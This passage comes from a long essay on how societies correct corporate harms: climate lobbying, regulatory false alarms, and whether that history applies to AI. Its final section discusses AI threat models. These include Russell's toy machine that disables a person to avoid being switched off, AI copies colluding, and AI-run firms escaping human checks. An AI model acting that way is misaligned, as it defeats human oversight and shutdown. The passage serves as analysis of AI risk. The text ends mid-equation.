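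In 1989, oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. Its scientific advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basis of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". They also rejected the main arguments of the scientists who doubted it. The coalition cut this rebuttal before distributing the paper and continued to present the doubters' arguments as serious in its public material.

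BP left the coalition in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999. The coalition closed in 2002, saying it had served its purpose. By then, President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required rich countries to cut emissions.

### Did the industry outwit everyone else?

In the United States, good evidence supports Russell's claim that the industry outwitted humanity. According to State Department notes for a 2001 meeting with the coalition, Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's advice. The sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent lobbying Congress on climate between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel, transport and electricity companies outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by about ten to one.

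Oil companies also prepared their own equipment for a warmer world. In the mid-1990s, engineers from Mobil, Shell and Exxon's Canadian affiliate allowed for a half-meter rise in sea level when they designed a gas project off Nova Scotia. In 2021 Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, told an undercover Greenpeace reporter that the company had aggressively fought some of the science. He said it backed a carbon tax partly because the tax would never pass. ExxonMobil's chief executive apologized and said McCoy's remarks did not represent the company's position.

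The evidence is much weaker for the rest of humanity. The International Energy Agency reported in 2020 that the seven biggest private oil companies held only 12% of the world's oil and gas reserves. State-owned companies held most of the rest, and a government that owns an oil company has its own reason to sell oil, whether or not anyone deceives it.

Norway is the best example of this partial correction. Its government has taxed carbon since 1991, accepts the science without reservation, and has made nearly all new cars there electric. But it also owns two-thirds of Equinor, a large oil company, and keeps exporting oil and gas.

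Customers also wanted the fuel, and cheap energy brought benefits that cigarettes never did. China relied mostly on coal for power while nearly 800 million of its people left extreme poverty, and this did not require the oil industry's campaign to cast doubt on climate science. The French government raised fuel taxes to limit climate change, but in 2018 it dropped the next increase after weeks of violent protests.

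Washington State voters rejected a carbon price twice. The 2016 proposal was a carbon tax that would have returned the money through other tax cuts. The oil industry spent little to stop it, some environmental groups disliked it, and 59% voted no. The 2018 proposal was a carbon fee that would have paid for clean energy. Oil companies spent about $31 million against it, and 57% voted no. The two proposals differed too much for a clean comparison, and the industry's money may have mattered a lot in 2018. But the 2016 tax lost without a big campaign against it, in a state more sympathetic to the environment than most.

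Countries struggled to agree on a climate treaty for reasons that had little to do with scientific doubt. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy. The resolution did not dispute the science, but senators and labor unions worried about losing jobs to China. According to figures Cass Sunstein used to compare the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. The American benefits were small partly because most of the treaty's benefits would have gone to other countries.

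So the companies outmaneuvered their opponents in Washington, and they had help from voters, unions and geography. "Outwitted humanity" gives them too much credit.

### How much delay the campaigns caused

There have been few attempts to measure how lobbying affects climate policy. In 2019, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode did so for the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions and let companies trade permits. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 by 219 to 212 but did not pass the Senate. Meng and Rode used stock prices to work out which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill, then combined this with records of their lobbying. They estimated that the combined lobbying for and against the bill lowered its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, at an expected cost of $60 billion in climate damage.

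The next major federal climate law came in 2022, twelve years after the bill failed. The 13-percentage-point drop in the bill's chance of passing therefore added roughly 1.6 years of expected delay (0.13 × 12). This probably understates the delay caused by the campaigns as a whole, since two decades of advertising and friendly experts had already influenced voters and the senators whom the lobbyists met in 2009.

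Comparing countries gives a larger estimate of the delay, as it did for asbestos. The European Union put a binding cap on carbon from power stations and factories in 2005. The United States still has no national cap 21 years later, although both had the same science. Campaigns to cast doubt on that science were weaker in Europe, but so were other obstacles. America produces far more oil and gas, Americans drive farther, and most laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Industry resistance also helped to defeat a European carbon tax in the 1990s, so Europe doesn't show what would have happened without lobbying. A reasonable guess is that the companies delayed American action by between several years and two decades, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

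The harm from a delay is easier to estimate. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports a UN finding that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Ten years of delay everywhere would add about 0.2°C. The United States produces roughly a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases, so ten years of delay there alone would directly add about 0.02°C. The indirect effect was probably larger, because other countries did less when the richest one stayed out and the United States might have made clean energy cheap sooner if it had acted.

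### Where correction stands in late 2026

Greenhouse gas emissions have nearly stopped growing but haven't begun to fall. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016.

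Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels should fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tons, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. Part of the reason is that the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies, and emissions from oil fell by 1.9%. China's emissions are down by 0.9% and the European Union's by 1.5%, while India's are up by 4.4%. Peat fires and damage to forests have more than canceled the global decline in fossil emissions. Total carbon dioxide emissions this year will be the highest in history, as Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*.

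Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. UNEP now considers passing 1.5°C unavoidable. In the best path it can find, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then comes back down. That path requires a 45% cut in emissions by 2035. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15%, if countries keep them.

Policies already in force would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and pledges would lead to 2.6°C (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026)). When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected 3 to 3.5°C. Recent progress is less clear. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) lowered the forecast for current policies from 3.1 to 2.8°C in a year, but attributed some of the change to new methods. It estimated 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully met their pledges, but that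 was before the United States left the agreement in January 2026.

Clean energy has done better than almost anyone expected. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and most new wind and solar plants now produce power more cheaply than new fossil fuel plants. About a quarter of new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles now cover two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024 and emits about half as much greenhouse gas as it did in 1990.

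Courts have gone further in recognizing climate obligations than in enforcing them. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held unanimously that international law obliges states to protect the climate. It added that a state might break the law by subsidizing fossil fuels or licensing new exploration, and might then owe compensation. The opinion isn't binding, but lawyers can cite it in cases where the ruling will be.

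U.S. cities and states have filed dozens of suits against oil companies, many accusing the companies of deceiving the public. Most of the suits have spent years in arguments over which court should hear them. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether federal law blocks a suit brought by Boulder, Colorado. A Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45%, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024. In 2025 a German court rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the power company RWE but accepted that emitters could, in principle, owe damages to people on the other side of the world. Tobacco companies won nearly every case for four decades before they lost, so early results aren't a good guide to the outcome.

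In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to limit them in car exhaust. The agency revoked that finding on February 12, 2026, and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. It says in its *Final Rule* (2026) that the Clean Air Act never authorized such standards and that the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. The law firm Jackson Walker notes in *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* that the administration argued about legal authority instead of climate science, so the reversal evidently didn't require manufactured doubt about the science.

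The February rule repealing the endangerment finding left limits on power plants and factories in place (Foley & Lardner, *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*). By September the EPA was undoing power plant standards too, and Earthjustice, an environmental law group, was challenging the repeal in court (*Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court*, 2026). According to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*, it is still unclear whether judges will accept a complete retreat from climate regulation.

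*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the research group Resources for the Future, estimates that repealing the standards for passenger vehicles and power plants will cost about $780 billion through ordinary air pollution, on top of the damage to the climate. That figure can't simply be subtracted from the EPA's $1.3 trillion, because the two cover different rules. The limits on lead in gasoline also rested on the Clean Air Act. When a correction depends on how an agency interprets one law, new leaders at the agency can undo it.

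### Carbon dioxide compared with CFCs

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Few; DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of world capacity | Many; 36 companies, 25 of them state-owned, supplied the fuel behind half of fossil emissions in 2023 |
| Substitutes | Available at once for most sprays, and within about a decade for refrigerators | Now cheap for electricity and many cars; still expensive for planes, steel and cement |
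| Cost | About $21 billion for the United States, by the EPA's estimate | About $2.2 trillion of clean energy investment worldwide in 2025 alone, some of which will come back as fuel savings |
| Visibility of harm | A hole over Antarctica that satellites could map | Gradual warming, mixed up with ordinary weather |
| Who pays | Chemical companies and their customers, most of whom barely noticed | Fuel buyers, mining towns and oil-exporting states, while much of the harm falls on poorer countries and later generations |

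The cost and quality of the substitutes seem to matter most, because the other obstacles shrink when the substitute is cheap. A country that saves money by building solar plants has reason to build them whatever its neighbors do, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. It also matters less who pays. China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, so it stands to gain from replacing coal, as DuPont did from replacing CFCs. Emissions have fallen most reliably in electricity, where the substitutes are good, and hardly at all in aviation and cement, where they aren't.

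A harm's visibility seems to matter less than the ozone story suggests. Heat waves, fires and floods have made warming much easier to see than it was in 1997, but the United States still revoked its endangerment finding. Visibility probably helps most when the harm is cheap to stop.

A treaty among the home countries of a few chemical companies was much easier to negotiate and check than one among every country that burns coal. But the large number of carbon dioxide producers would be less of an obstacle if their customers had alternatives to fossil fuels.

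Solar power became cheap partly because of government policy. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled, so ten doublings reduce it by about 90% (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). This decline depended on people buying panels while they were still expensive. Germany encouraged this from 2000 by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity, and Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories with help from their government.

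Exxon was early to solar power. In 1973 it funded Solar Power Corporation, which cut the price of panels from about $100 a watt to $20, but Exxon left the business in the 1980s after oil prices fell. DuPont had likewise stopped looking for CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded. If governments had put a price on carbon in the 1980s, Exxon might have had a reason to continue, and solar power might have become cheap a decade or more sooner. The industry's resistance may therefore have done the most damage by delaying substitutes, an effect that no estimate of a single bill's chances can measure.

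The harm also lasts longer than ozone depletion, which can be reversed within decades. When carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, the warming mostly stops but doesn't reverse for centuries, unless people take the gas out of the air. New forests remove some of it. The Global Carbon Project calculates that all the newer methods together now remove less in a year than the world's fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

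## Whether the famous cases represent the whole record

People remember leaded gasoline, tobacco, asbestos and fossil fuels largely because governments took decades to correct them, or still haven't. Hardly anyone writes the history of a hazard that regulators dealt with in two years. So these cases can show how correction fails but not how often, just as a collection of plane crashes can't show what share of flights crash. (CFCs are an exception, since they are famous partly because the correction came fairly quickly.)

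A full record would include every combination of real and imaginary hazards with early action and none:

| | People acted early | People did not act early |
|---|---|---|
| **The hazard was real** | Harms stopped early, such as thalidomide in the United States | *False negatives*, where people ignored a warning, such as asbestos; also harms that nobody has noticed |
| **The hazard was not real** | *False positives*, such as the cancer warning on saccharin | Alarms that governments rightly ignored, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer |

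The debate about AI relies mostly on false negatives, the real harms that society was slow to act on. Including harms that were stopped early would make society look better at controlling companies, while including harms that nobody noticed would make it look worse. False positives, where the suspected harm wasn't real, show the downsides of acting on weak evidence.

Missing cases can badly distort the record. Suppose two countries, Alder and Birch, each face 100 serious hazards. Alder stops 95 early and corrects five late. Birch stops five early, corrects five late and never notices the other 90. A historian in either country could write the same book about five scandalous delays, even though Alder stops far more hazards early. If the historian in Birch also looked for early successes, they would find five and might conclude that Birch stops half its hazards early, when it stops only 5%.

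Some corporate harms have probably still not been noticed. In 2013 the European Environment Agency put the number of chemicals in commercial use at 100,000. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency looked at the roughly 3,000 chemicals that Americans made or imported in the largest quantities, and found no public results from basic toxicity tests for 43% of them. Most of these chemicals may be harmless, but the harm from PFOA might still be unnoticed if one lawyer hadn't taken a farmer's case.

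### How the European Environment Agency chose its cases

The two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* are the best-known collection of these histories. For the first volume, published in 2001, the European Environment Agency picked 14 "well-known hazards" whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. The agency acknowledged that all 14 were false negatives.

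The editors asked industry representatives for examples of false positives. Some recommended a list of about 25 scares in a book from the American Council on Science and Health, a group partly funded by industry. The editors offered to print the strongest half dozen, but after a closer look, the people who had recommended the list didn't think the cases were robust enough. This is mildly embarrassing for the critics of regulation, but inviting examples is much less thorough than searching for them.

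The Agency disclosed that many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had helped discover the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the one on asbestos, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. Such people know the evidence very well, but they may also remember the early warnings as clearer than they seemed at the time.

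The European Environment Agency took advice on topics for the 2013 volume from its scientific committee and from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, the doctor who studied asbestos insulation workers. It added lead, tobacco, mercury poisoning in Japan and other cases. The agency concluded from nine of these histories that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier. That conclusion follows partly from the choice of cases, since most were hazards whose early warnings had already proved correct.

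### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The second volume also contains the most thorough search for false positives, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* by Hansen and Tickner. It gives a fuller account of results first published by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

They searched books, journals and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. More than a quarter appear in the American Council on Science and Health's book.

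They confirmed a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk with a binding measure, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence had given at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national ones, and read the journals only if they found neither.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
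|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that no government acted on | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Confirmed false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include ozone depletion, global warming, asbestos in schools and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. So in four of the five famous cases, critics of regulation had dismissed at least part of the harm as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some companies deliberately encouraged such claims as another form of manufactured doubt.

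The critics were closer to the truth in other cases. Two books from the 1990s argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to America's forests. A federal assessment in 1996 found harm in some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, but not in most other forests. The risk was real, but the critics were partly right that it was small.

### Why so few cases passed the test

It is much harder to prove something harmless than to prove it harmful. The World Health Organization's cancer agency put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. Henry Miller, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, complained in The Washington Times (2004) that false alarms are hard to expose because harm could always appear at a higher dose or after another year.

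The usual tests for cause and effect, devised by Austin Bradford Hill, who had studied smoking with Richard Doll, are also lopsided. According to a paper on the lessons of the European Environment Agency's case studies, meeting one of Hill's criteria is evidence of harm, but failing to meet it is not evidence against harm.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made the opposite complaint, that the researchers counted cases as real too easily. According to Cox, they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical links as known causes. Such criteria could label even a nonexistent risk "real". But at least one doubtful verdict does not favor regulators. The list classes mad cow disease and its human form as undecided, although the human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain by 2013.

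Mobile phones are a good check on the undecided cases. The scare took off in 1993, when a Florida man who blamed his wife's brain tumor on her phone appeared on CNN. Miller calculated that about 3,600 brain cancers would be expected among 60 million phone owners even if they never used their phones, so somebody would always have such a story. Hansen and Tickner relied on studies up to about 2010. Most of those found no link, but a few found slightly more tumors after ten years of use. Lennart Hardell, who had published some of the main studies reporting a link, was the lead author of the same volume's chapter on phones as an emerging hazard.

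In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization covered 63 studies and found no link between phones and brain cancer, even in people who had used phones for ten years or more. Brain cancer rates have also stayed roughly flat while nearly everyone acquired a phone. Some doubt remains, partly because a large American experiment found more heart tumors in male rats after heavy whole-body exposure to phone radiation. But the evidence of safety probably now passes the 67% test. In 2014 Belgium banned the sale of phones designed for children under seven, so phones would count as a false positive there and as an unheeded alarm in countries that did nothing.

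Silicone breast implants are a messier example, because the original alarm looks false but the product did carry a different risk that few people had suspected. The FDA restricted the implants in 1992 over fears that they caused diseases of the immune system. A major review in 1999 found no convincing evidence of this, and the FDA allowed them back in 2006. Five years later it reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, and doctors have since confirmed the link.

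If every undecided case turned out to be a regulated false alarm, the number of such false alarms would rise from four to 36 of the 88 cases, or 41%. That is an upper limit, because some of the undecided cases will prove real and governments never regulated others.

The definition also leaves out false alarms that did harm without any government acting. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and much larger studies found no link. But many British parents refused it, and by 2008 measles was again spreading continuously in Britain. Lawsuits over birth defects drove Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, off the American market in 1983. Later studies cleared it, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients in 2013.

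### Four out of 88 what?

Hansen and Tickner's numbers can't support their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their 88 cases are accusations that regulators overreacted, not a sample of regulations, so four out of 88 is the share of accusations that were clearly right. To learn how often regulators overreact, someone would have to check a sample of regulations.

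The other half of the comparison has a similar problem. The false negatives in the Agency's volumes were included because experts already accepted them as false negatives. Nobody collected 88 alleged failures to act and tested each one as strictly. Many would probably prove to be real failures, but the share is unknown.

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample. According to the Resources review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he examined 31 warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had selected because they caused public controversy. With a generation of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 to be valid and 13 (42%) to be false alarms.

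That figure counts warnings whether or not governments acted on them, so it isn't a rate of over-regulation either. Public controversies may also involve weaker evidence than routine safety decisions. But the figure suggests that false alarms are common, even if false positives in the strict sense are rare. The difference may arise because governments ignore many false alarms, or because it is hard to prove afterward that a regulated hazard never existed. For example, Mazur treated the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukemia as unsupported in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, while Hansen and Tickner listed electromagnetic fields as undecided.

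Mazur found that true warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from government officials or campaigners. Doll and Hill's study of smoking and Molina and Rowland's theory about CFCs both fit this pattern. Lucy Deane, a government inspector who was right about asbestos, is an exception. The amount of news coverage did not indicate whether a warning was true.

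### What mistaken caution costs

Only two of the four confirmed false positives, saccharin and food irradiation, restricted a product or process that companies wanted to sell. In the other two, the US government prepared for a natural threat that did not return as feared. In 1971, for example, it had farmers plant extra corn in case a crop disease came back as badly as it had the year before.

The swine flu program of 1976 was the most harmful. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Experts advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee's minutes record no real discussion of this. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease,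 was at least five times as common among vaccinated people, and the government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

The program and the lawsuits cost roughly $225 million. The 1968 flu pandemic killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented an equally expensive pandemic, it was worth the money as long as the chance of one was above about 6% (225 / 3,900). The threshold would be higher if the vaccine prevented only part of the damage. The program could therefore have been a reasonable decision even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

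Hansen and Tickner think false positives may do less lasting damage because people can catch them quickly. Officials caught the swine flu mistake within a year. But saccharin carried a warning label for 23 years after a study found bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think the rats' cancer develops through a process that doesn't apply to humans. The FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve new uses of irradiation until the 1980s. The US Department of Agriculture later estimated that the benefits of irradiating food would be more than twice the costs.

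A table that sorts cases only by whether the hazard was real leaves out overreactions to real hazards, which may be the most harmful kind. Nuclear power doesn't count as a false positive, because reactors can have serious accidents and produce dangerous waste, but Japan's response to the Fukushima accident in 2011 is an example of overreaction. Japan shut down all its reactors, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that more people died because they used less heating in cold weather than died from the accident itself. The decline of nuclear power in the United States is a weaker example, because fear of accidents can't explain all of it. Utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, mostly for financial reasons and more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

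### Disasters that never came

Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky often compare him to people who predicted other catastrophes. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens him to Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Soon afterward, Ehrlich said the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years". Famines killed millions of people that decade, but harvests grew faster than the population, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did then.

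Ehrlich's failure shows that a qualified scientist can give a confident, popular and badly wrong warning, but it is weak evidence about whether a different warning is right. Collections of failed predictions have the same flaw as collections of ignored warnings, since someone compiling past panics has no reason to include the ones that proved justified.

It can be hard to tell whether a prediction failed. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits and might have read the new year as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The European Environment Agency mentioned this "millennium bug" as a possible false positive. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often used software that its makers had already fixed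 for everyone. Someone might now call the ozone hole an exaggerated scare too if the Montreal Protocol didn't have monitoring stations.

### Harms that people stopped early

The clearest success is the American handling of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1960 its American distributor applied to the FDA, where Frances Kelsey kept refusing approval because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, and only a small number of American babies were affected. The law already required evidence of safety before a new drug could be sold, so Kelsey didn't have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous. Yandell Henderson had wanted the same burden of proof for leaded gasoline in 1925.

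The European Environment Agency lists other early actions by the United States. In the early 1970s the country banned the use of meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a brain disease, in food and animal feed, which may have helped it avoid mad cow disease. The Delaney Clause, a 1950s law, banned food additives that cause cancer in animals. The law provided protection, but it also led the FDA to propose a ban on saccharin, which was a false alarm.

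At least one of the 88 alleged false alarms led to a successful correction. Nitrites prevent botulism in cured meat, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form cancer-causing chemicals, a concern that critics called an unfounded scare. In 1978 the government required bacon makers to use less nitrite, rather than banning it, and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after a testing program began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of these chemicals.

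A search for people who acted many years ahead gave a less encouraging result. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 possible cases for about half an hour each. It looked for people who tackled a severe and complex new problem at least a decade in advance, with little support from other scientists and no chance to learn from mistakes along the way. None clearly qualified, though six seemed worth further study, including Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Clair Patterson scored near the bottom because the lead he measured was already in the air.

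By this standard, even a perfect response to leaded gasoline in 1925 would have scored badly. The survey is therefore evidence that extreme foresight is rare, or at least hard to find in 10 to 20 hours, but not that early correction is rare. Lists of successful foresight are also selective. Carl Shulman, who works on the long-term effects of AI, offered some examples in a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI*, but warned that many are known because they were prescient or had an impact.

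### Whether the worst harms are the ones society misses

The corporate record could be alarming even if most hazards are stopped early, because the exceptions may have done most of the damage. If a society stops 95 hazards that would each have killed a thousand people but misses five that each kill a million, it has stopped 95% of the hazards but prevented only about 2% of the deaths. Tobacco's death toll makes this a serious argument.

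But a harm can also become large because people correct it late. Thalidomide looks like a small problem in American history because Kelsey kept it off the market. CFCs look much less harmful than tobacco partly because governments restricted them before most of the damage occurred. To find out whether society does worse on the largest hazards, researchers would have to estimate how much damage each one would have done if nobody had acted. They have done this carefully for ozone depletion, but for few of the other hazards that governments stopped early.

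## Whether the record carries over to AI systems

Even a complete record of corporate harms would only describe organizations made up of people. Some researchers think companies have so little in common with a superintelligence that their history should neither reassure nor alarm anyone about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the most detailed case for this. He objects both to the claim that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a company and to the claim that companies are the real danger.

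### What a company can't do

Yudkowsky thinks a company is often a worse strategist than its smartest employee. If Microsoft had played the board game Go against the world champion in 2010, when computers still played it badly, it would have lost, because a committee of employees would not have played much better than the company's strongest player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on separate parts, but Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design.

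Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show why adding people helps so little. Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a company always picks the best idea its people offer. The best of 100 ideas then scores about 150 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 165. Asking everyone on Earth would raise the score to only about 230. (Miles quoted smaller gains from a simulation, but the pattern is the same.)

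The model overstates how capable companies are, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers don't always recognize the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to an expert commentator, and AlphaGo won the game. Miles thinks a company would almost certainly have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it.

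A company also can't react faster than the people in it, although more staff can do more work at once. Miles compares this to mailing someone a hard disk, which delivers an enormous amount of data but takes several days. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can sometimes keep up with companies, whereas software could be both fast and able to do a great deal at once.

Yudkowsky adds that employees have interests of their own. Even tobacco company employees would have balked at a plan that killed them and everyone they knew. Companies also compete with others of similar ability, and they deal with governments and a public that think as fast as they do.

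Katja Grace challenged people who fear AI to say what makes it more dangerous than a corporation, and these differences are one answer. Nate Soares replied that people can't combine into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, someone would need to give those corporations good values. So he accepts Grace's parallel but denies that any real company is capable enough for it to matter.

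Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, replied at greater length that a company has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. They argue that it employs a small part of humanity, and that its members only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. But they expect AI developers to keep building more capable systems, because people want things that are hard to get. For example, if one party uses AI to win elections, the other needs an AI that can beat it. Their argument therefore requires only that some superhuman AI could eventually overpower humanity, even if the first one couldn't.

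One reader objected that this threshold moves, because people will get better at controlling AI and can use some AI systems to restrain others. A modern soldier could defeat many ancient ones, but no soldier today can conquer a country alone, because other people have modern weapons too. Military coups often fail because the plotters can't trust each other. The objection is a good one if conspiring would be as hard for AI systems as it is for officers, but it might be much easier for copies of one system.

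Companies differ so much from a superintelligence that decades of managing DuPont are weak evidence about managing one. But another of Grace's readers pointed out that companies are building AI. An AI disaster would therefore belong in the corporate record too. For now, a government that wants to control AI mostly has to control businesses with employees, investors and offices, and the histories of lead and tobacco are much better evidence about that.

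### Which restraints would still work

Companies were easier to restrain because employees could expose wrongdoing, executives feared prison, organizations moved slowly, and every company needed courts and customers. Some of these conditions would disappear if AI systems ran a firm with only a few human staff.

Merrell Williams and Jeffrey Wigand exposed a tobacco company from the inside. If 200 employees know a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 5%. Two hundred copies of one AI model would not make up for the missing employees, because copies with the same training would tend to make the same choice. But engineers can record everything an AI system writes and does, which nobody could do with DuPont's managers. They could also train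 it to report wrongdoing. An AI-run firm might therefore be easier to inspect than a human one, if outsiders can see the records.

Losing the fear of prison may matter less than it seems, since hardly any executives went to prison in the five main cases. That fear probably does more to prevent other harms, which are missing from the record because they never happened. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company that would profit from murdering a rival's chief executive. The company would get most of the benefit, but the people who arranged the murder would take the legal risk.

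People can't jail an AI system, but they can threaten to switch it off. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell described a toy problem in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the person. The plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button. Tony Zador replied that a real robot would have to account for retaliation. Both points can be true, because a threat deters a machine that expects to lose a fight but gives a machine that expects to win a reason to act first.

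Governments were slow to act even when the companies they faced were slow too. The Ethyl Corporation did not need to move quickly, because it could keep selling leaded gasoline for as long as nobody acted. An AI system that acts faster than a company might not add much to the time a government needs to respond, but it could greatly reduce the time available.

Dependence on other people is probably the most lasting restraint. AI systems need chips and electricity, and an AI-run firm would still need a bank account and enforceable contracts. A government could cut these off, unless the system was running on untraced computers or the government had come to rely on it too heavily. Customers would be a weaker check, since many smokers kept buying cigarettes after the harm was widely known.

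### Editing the objective

Yann LeCun expected controlling AI to be "much, much easier" than controlling people or their organizations, because engineers can change an AI system's objective directly, while governments can influence a company only from outside, through penalties and rewards. Nobody could directly change Ethyl's objective from profit to children's health, for example.

Yoshua Bengio agreed that people have more control over machines than over each other, but thought future systems might be clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a *generative adversarial network*, in which one program makes images and another, the discriminator, judges which images are fake. Bengio, who helped invent these networks, replied that such judges tend to be biased. Engineers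 have to keep updating the discriminator, or the image-maker ends up producing one kind of image that scores well.

Jenner and Treutlein explain when a flaw in an objective is dangerous. Let $U(s)$ be how good an outcome $s$ really is, and $U'(s)$ the score the AI system gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s'$ is the outcome with the highest score and $s^*$ is the one that is really best, then

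$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \varepsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$

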